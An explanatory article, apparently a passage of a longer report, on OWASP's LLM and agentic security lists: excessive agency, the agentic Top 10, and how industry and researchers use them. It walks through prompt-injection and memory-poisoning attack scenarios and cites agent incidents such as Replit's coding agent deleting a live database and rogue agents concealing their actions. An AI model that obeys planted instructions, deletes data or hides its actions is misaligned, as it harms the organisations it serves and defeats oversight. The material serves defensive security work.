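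This advice makes excessive agency central. Its entry lists three causes. An email assistant has excessive functionality if it can send messages but only needs to read them. It has excessive permissions if it can open every employee's mailbox but needs only one. It has excessive autonomy if it deletes messages without asking anybody. Each of these flaws increases what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though none makes the model easier to fool.

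The entry's text changed little in 2026, according to *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from NTTデータ先端技術, a Japanese IT company in the NTT Data group. The company concludes that a risk people had already described was now appearing in practice. It also quotes a new example from the prompt injection entry, in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket, feedback form or issue tracker that the victim's model trusts. The model then uses the victim's higher privileges to do things the attacker could not, such as copying a database.

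Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, summarizes a column in which Wilson recommends four safeguards. In the support ticket case, they would work as follows:

1. The agent gets a tool that can only read tickets, instead of a general connection to the company's systems.
2. It acts under the identity of the employee who made the request, with access only to what that employee's task requires.
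3. A separate program checks each action against fixed rules before anything happens, and refuses to export the customer database.
4. A person approves any action that would be hard to reverse.

The attacker could still fool the model, and might get it to write a false summary or reveal something from the tickets it can read, but would not get the database. Constantin notes that Wilson works at a security company, but Wilson's advice doesn't depend on buying any particular product, and the first two safeguards mostly involve giving the agent less access.

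The leads say this approach runs through all ten entries, but it fits some much better than others. OWASP recommends limited permissions, access controls or output checks for six of them: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Supply chain attacks and poisoning call for checks on where models and data come from, and unbounded consumption needs spending limits. The approach fits misinformation worst, because a false answer can do harm if somebody believes it, even when the model has no special permissions.

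### Maccherone's objection

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, thinks the list's treatment of excessive agency could make systems less secure. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency," provided that it is "pointed at the right thing." In his view, an AI system can find and repair its own weaknesses only if it has enough freedom to act, so owners who restrict it to make it safer also limit its ability to close security gaps. He would have people set the general direction and let the system do the repairs.

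Maccherone also doubts that companies can control agents by approving their behavior in advance. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before its release because its code stays the same, but an agent decides what to do as it runs and may do something different each time. He agrees with the leads' advice in principle, but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps. He would prefer systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt to prevent the same failure from recurring.

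Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access-control software, responds to the second argument in the same article. He says nobody can guarantee what a model will do, but a company can set firm limits on what it is able to do. If an agent's credentials give it access to only one customer record, it cannot read the others, however unpredictable its behavior. The company can also make the credentials expire quickly and revoke them when something goes wrong.

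Hayes's reply is weaker against the argument about self-repair, since an agent that fixes software must be able to change it. Having the agent work on a separate copy would resolve part of the conflict. It could investigate and write a repair freely there, and something outside the model would test the repair before it reached the live system. Pete Pickerill of the database company Liquibase recommends this kind of outside verification for any agent that touches live systems. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, which matters when an attack is already under way.

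Maccherone's preference for feedback also has a limit, because a system can learn from a failure only after it happens. That may be acceptable for a faulty repair that the owner can undo in a minute, but much less so for a leaked customer database or a deleted backup. Attackers could also fool a repair agent, and one with permission to change its own safeguards would be an especially valuable target. Maccherone's approach is therefore strongest where mistakes are easy to detect and reverse, and Wilson's fourth safeguard already leaves room for it there by reserving human approval for other actions.

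## How did the project move into AI agents, and who uses its guidance?

One of the ten entries in the LLM Top 10 covers excessive agency, but by 2025 the project's leaders thought that AI agents needed more coverage. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency but had to "go deeper". The LLM Top 10 treats a model as one component of an application, which the developer secures by checking inputs and outputs. An agent also keeps information between sessions, chooses its own tools, logs in to other systems and passes work to other agents.

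John Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario lead this work through the Agentic Security Initiative, which published its first guide to agent threats in February 2025. The December update, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), identifies memory and tools as the two main new ways to attack an agent. An agent with memory may store a malicious instruction and follow it weeks later, during an unrelated task, whereas without memory the instruction usually has no effect after the conversation ends. Combining tools is risky because an agent can fetch confidential data with one tool and put it in a reply that an outsider can read, even if each tool enforces its own limits.

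Tools also complicate identity, because an agent often has more access than the person giving it instructions. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful credential for a company's GitHub account. During a handoff, the credential leaks to a second agent that should have very little access. An attacker then asks the second agent to make the company's private code public, and it does. The usual advice on excessive agency would not have been enough, because the developer gave the second agent few permissions and it got the rest from the first.

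The initiative didn't try to replace the LLM Top 10. The guide refers readers to that older list for weaknesses in document search, and its opening chapters also refer them there for supply chain attacks, with more research promised. The later agentic list has a separate entry for supply chain attacks.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) released the new list on 10 December 2025. Keren Katz of the security company Tenable led the work on it with Sotiropoulos. The code for each entry begins with ASI, which stands for Agentic Security Initiative.

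| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Case the leads cited at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email or document gives the agent an attacker's goal | EchoLeak, a data leak through Microsoft's Copilot |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much access | None named |
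| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious tool, prompt or outside agent while running | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory steers later tasks | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
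| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents and grows | None named |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent is convincing | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal what it does | Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database |

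Several of these risks can combine in one attack. Sotiropoulos's slides include a fraudulent payment, which could happen like this:

1. An attacker puts a false statement about a supplier into a document, and a company's agent saves it to memory (ASI06).
2. Weeks later, the agent checks a payment to that supplier, relies on the false statement and concludes that the payment follows company policy.
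3. The agent tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements.
4. The employee believes it and approves the payment (ASI09).

This company has an employee approve the payment, as Wilson recommends for actions that are hard to reverse. The approval fails because the employee relies on information from the compromised agent. Sotiropoulos recommends checking information before an agent stores it and isolating memories from one another. It would be simpler to have the payment system compare the account number with the company's own supplier records, which the attacker hasn't touched.

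TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* calls the principle behind the list "least agency", which means an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle extends the older advice on excessive agency to memory, credentials and communication with other agents.

The leads wrote of the ten entries, "These are not theoretical risks." They had good grounds for saying so about some of them, but they named a case for only six. In his January slides, Sotiropoulos illustrated the other four with invented scenarios, such as a security agent that mistakes normal traffic for an attack and prompts other agents to shut down the network. Some of the named cases were demonstrations, such as the Auto-GPT attack by researchers at Positive Security. A list about a new technology can sensibly include risks that have not yet caused much harm, but the leads should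 have made clearer which ones those were.

OWASP says more than 100 people contributed to the list. An expert review board of 11 then gave feedback. Its members included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, two researchers from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and staff from Microsoft, Amazon's AWS, Cisco and Oracle. OWASP also said the European Commission was represented, but the leads' list of members includes nobody from the Commission. The closest match is Alejandro Saucedo, whom they describe as an adviser to the EU. The leads also consulted banks, Airbus and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

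Vassilev called the result "timely, technically sound, and immediately actionable". Although he had helped to review the list, his praise is more credible than most of the launch quotes, which came largely from companies selling AI security. Expert review is good for catching technical mistakes and unclear advice. It is less useful for deciding whether the list has the right ten risks in the right order, and the leads' launch announcements didn't include vote totals or incident counts.

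### From a list to controls

By mid-2026, the project had produced so much guidance that its leaders worried about the volume. While helping to present a maturity framework in June, Sotiropoulos told the audience that "there is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again". The framework, which the project had published on 3 June, is meant to make the guidance easier to apply.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) explains that a company places each agent on two scales. One describes what the company has deployed, from tools that staff use without permission to custom agents and multi-agent systems. The other describes how well the company governs its agents, from improvised rules to continuous monitoring and automatic enforcement. A table then shows whether the level of governance matches what the company has deployed.

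Suppose a company lets a coding agent run commands on its cloud systems, but has only a general AI policy and tests the agent occasionally. The agent is too powerful for that level of oversight. The company can add better controls, such as live monitoring and credentials that expire quickly, or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, argued that most organizations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them.

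The second option is close to Wilson's advice on excessive agency. Sotiropoulos seems to share some of Maccherone's worry about restricting AI too much, since he said that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability". The framework allows powerful agents as long as the company provides the oversight they need.

The Agent Control Standard offers one way to enforce such limits. According to Forkast, Zenity developed the standard, so it presumably also donated it to the project, though OWASP did not name the donor in its September 2026 announcement. According to the standard's May launch announcement, an agent platform checks with separate policy software at set points, such as before the agent calls a tool, stores a memory or runs code, and the policy software allows, denies or modifies the action.

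In November, the initiative added another guide for developers and security teams, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026).

### Downloads and followers

The project's leaders often point to its popularity. According to OWASP, people downloaded the 2026 LLM Top 10 more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. That is a lot for a technical security document, but the figure includes people who never opened the file and may include repeat downloads.

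In the headline of the same announcement, OWASP said that the community had passed 30,000 members. In the text, it specified that these were members "on LinkedIn", where following a page takes one click, so the number measures audience. OWASP had reported more than 5,500 members in November 2024, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project reported more than 25,000 in March 2026. A count from 2025 added together Slack, LinkedIn and the newsletter, so it could include the same person three times. The project has clearly become much better known, but these numbers are too hard to compare to give a reliable growth rate.

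### Products and frameworks that use the lists

An organization's use of the lists is more informative when it builds them into its own work. Security companies do this readily. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, for example, links features of the company's Prisma AIRS product to at least five of the agentic entries. This shows that the list gives vendors and customers a common vocabulary, but not that the product stops the risks. Palo Alto Networks also sponsors the project.

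When the agentic list launched, Sotiropoulos and colleagues said that Microsoft and NVIDIA had cited the initiative's earlier guides in their own publications on agent safety, and that AWS and Microsoft had referred to its threat guide in products or embedded it. They also said that GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, had put the initiative's proposal for an agent naming service into production. GoDaddy's is the most substantial example because the company built and now runs a service, although that service is not part of the Top 10. Microsoft and AWS employees also sat on the review board, so both companies were partly citing work they had helped with.

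In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, FINOS, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software in finance, links six of the list's ten entries to its own AI governance framework. This is better evidence for the list itself because FINOS doesn't sell security products, so it has less to gain from the list's popularity.

Cisco uses the lists, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits them with turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test. The report also criticizes them for covering little of an AI system's life cycle, giving too little detail on how attacks unfold, and being hard to turn into specific controls. Some of this is unavoidable in a list of ten items meant to raise awareness. The complaint about controls is more serious because the leads want companies to act on the lists. It helps explain why they went on to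 work on a maturity framework and a control standard.

A procurement rule would be stronger evidence of use than a citation. If a government or a large bank required its suppliers to address the Top 10, they could lose business by ignoring it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named adopters in December 2025 but gave no example of such a rule among them.

The project has also made its own map between its guidance and other frameworks, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company that already follows an ISO standard could use the crosswalk to see which of its controls help against memory poisoning and where it has gaps.

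The project made the crosswalk's links to those 25 frameworks itself, so they are not evidence that the frameworks have adopted OWASP's lists. It could map its risks to the EU AI Act even if no EU official had read the lists. FINOS's citations are stronger evidence of adoption because an outside organization chose to make them.

### Formal standards

Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, works more directly with the organizations that write formal standards. OWASP's *AI Exchange* describes a free 383-page guide that it says "shaped" both ISO/IEC 27090, a global standard for AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The SANS Institute, a security training organization that works with the Exchange, reports that the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, is co-editor of the EU standard. SANS isn't a neutral source, but co-editing a standard is a more specific claim than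 having influenced one.

The two OWASP projects have different strengths. The leads of the GenAI Security Project can publish a new list whenever they think the risks have changed. Standards usually take longer because more parties have to agree on them, but regulators and customers can cite them in binding rules and contracts. OWASP, NIST, SANS and several other organizations have also started a forum called MOSAIC to coordinate their work on AI security. Van der Veer said the forum's job is not to build another framework.

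Sotiropoulos has followed a similar route through the British government. The *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records that the department commissioned him to write a guide to implementing the code. At the time, he was a security architect at Kainos and a co-lead of the LLM Top 10. Officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each draft. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, the government published the code and the guide on 31 January 2025, and compliance with the code is voluntary.

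DSIT planned to submit both documents to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), where the code would become the basis of a technical specification and Sotiropoulos's guide the basis of a companion report, TR 104 128. In December 2025, ETSI released EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI that builds on the UK code, as the trade association techUK explains in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). The AI Standards Hub has since reported that EN 304 223 was formally adopted as a European Norm.

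Sotiropoulos slightly overstates his guide's role when he describes it as "now part of" the ETSI standard. EN 304 223 contains the requirements, while the guide informs the report on how to meet them. His work is still a contribution to public policy, and probably the clearest case of a government relying on one of the project's leaders. It is weaker evidence that the government has adopted the project's lists, because a department can hire an expert for his knowledge without endorsing everything he has helped to write.

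### How researchers use the categories

Researchers have found the lists useful for sorting incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of failures by AI agents and other autonomous systems. All 451 records within the agentic list's scope fit at least one of its categories. Most of the other 36 involve systems that don't use generative AI.

Of the 451 records, 350 (78%) fit more than one category, with an average of 2.14 each. This makes it more plausible that prompt injection's incident count in the 2026 LLM ranking is low because each incident received only one label. It isn't proof, because the registry uses the agentic list and its own rules.

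*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted 100 GitHub security advisories using the 2025 LLM Top 10. Supply chain was the largest category, with 44 advisories. Many of these involved familiar software flaws, such as letting an attacker run system commands or leaving a service open without a login. None of the 100 advisories involved misinformation or system prompt leakage. The absence of misinformation fits the suspicion that its high incident count in OWASP's ranking came mostly from the harm database.

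Other researchers use the lists to show what their tools cover:

- *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) presents a test environment for attacks on agents. It includes at least one attack from 11 of 25 OWASP categories, made up of the ten LLM risks and the 15 threats in the initiative's first guide. It partly covers three more.
- *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a system for blocking harmful agent behavior. Its categories cover eight of the ten LLM risks but only six of the ten agentic ones. The missing four are supply chain, communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.
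- *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) uses the LLM list as the basis for testing Meta's Llama models.

A shared list makes it easier to see what each of these papers leaves out. SingGuard-NSFA, for example, omits several risks that arise when agents depend on one another, which would be harder to notice if every research group invented its own categories. But a paper can cover a category without covering much of it. In the kernel-level study, one type of attack is enough for a category to count as represented.

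The comparison most favorable to OWASP is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), which scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. But the paper also reports that no framework covered a majority of the threats in any single category, which seems impossible if OWASP covered 65.3% of them overall.

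The 65.3% is probably an average score. The researchers used a three-point scale and expected a framework to average at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 is 65.3% of the maximum, so OWASP would have finished first but fallen just short of the expected average. On that scale, even a framework that covered nothing would get 33%. The threat list also has a weakness, because the team used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidate threats and had one certified professional do the initial review. The ranking is a mildly good sign for OWASP, but the percentage should not be read as the share of threats it addresses.

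An earlier paper, *Securing AI Systems* (2025), gives a more modest assessment. It praises the LLM Top 10 as practical and clear, but notes that the list does not describe attackers' methods in detail and may be less useful for AI systems that don't use language models.

### Do the lists reduce incidents?

None of this research shows that organizations using the lists have fewer security incidents, and the project doesn't claim that they do. In its September 2026 announcement, it reported downloads, members and new resources, but no reduction in attacks or losses.

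Such an effect would be hard to measure. Companies that adopt the lists probably care more about security to begin with, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse at first, because it starts noticing attacks it used to miss. A convincing study would need to compare similar companies and count incidents the same way before and after some adopted the guidance.

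The project could start with its Adoption Challenge, which offers support, recognition and certification to organizations that put the agentic list into practice. If it also asked participants to test their agents with the same set of attacks before and after making changes, it could at least learn whether the advice makes those attacks less successful. The results would not depend on anyone noticing incidents, although they would not show how the agents fare against new kinds of attack.
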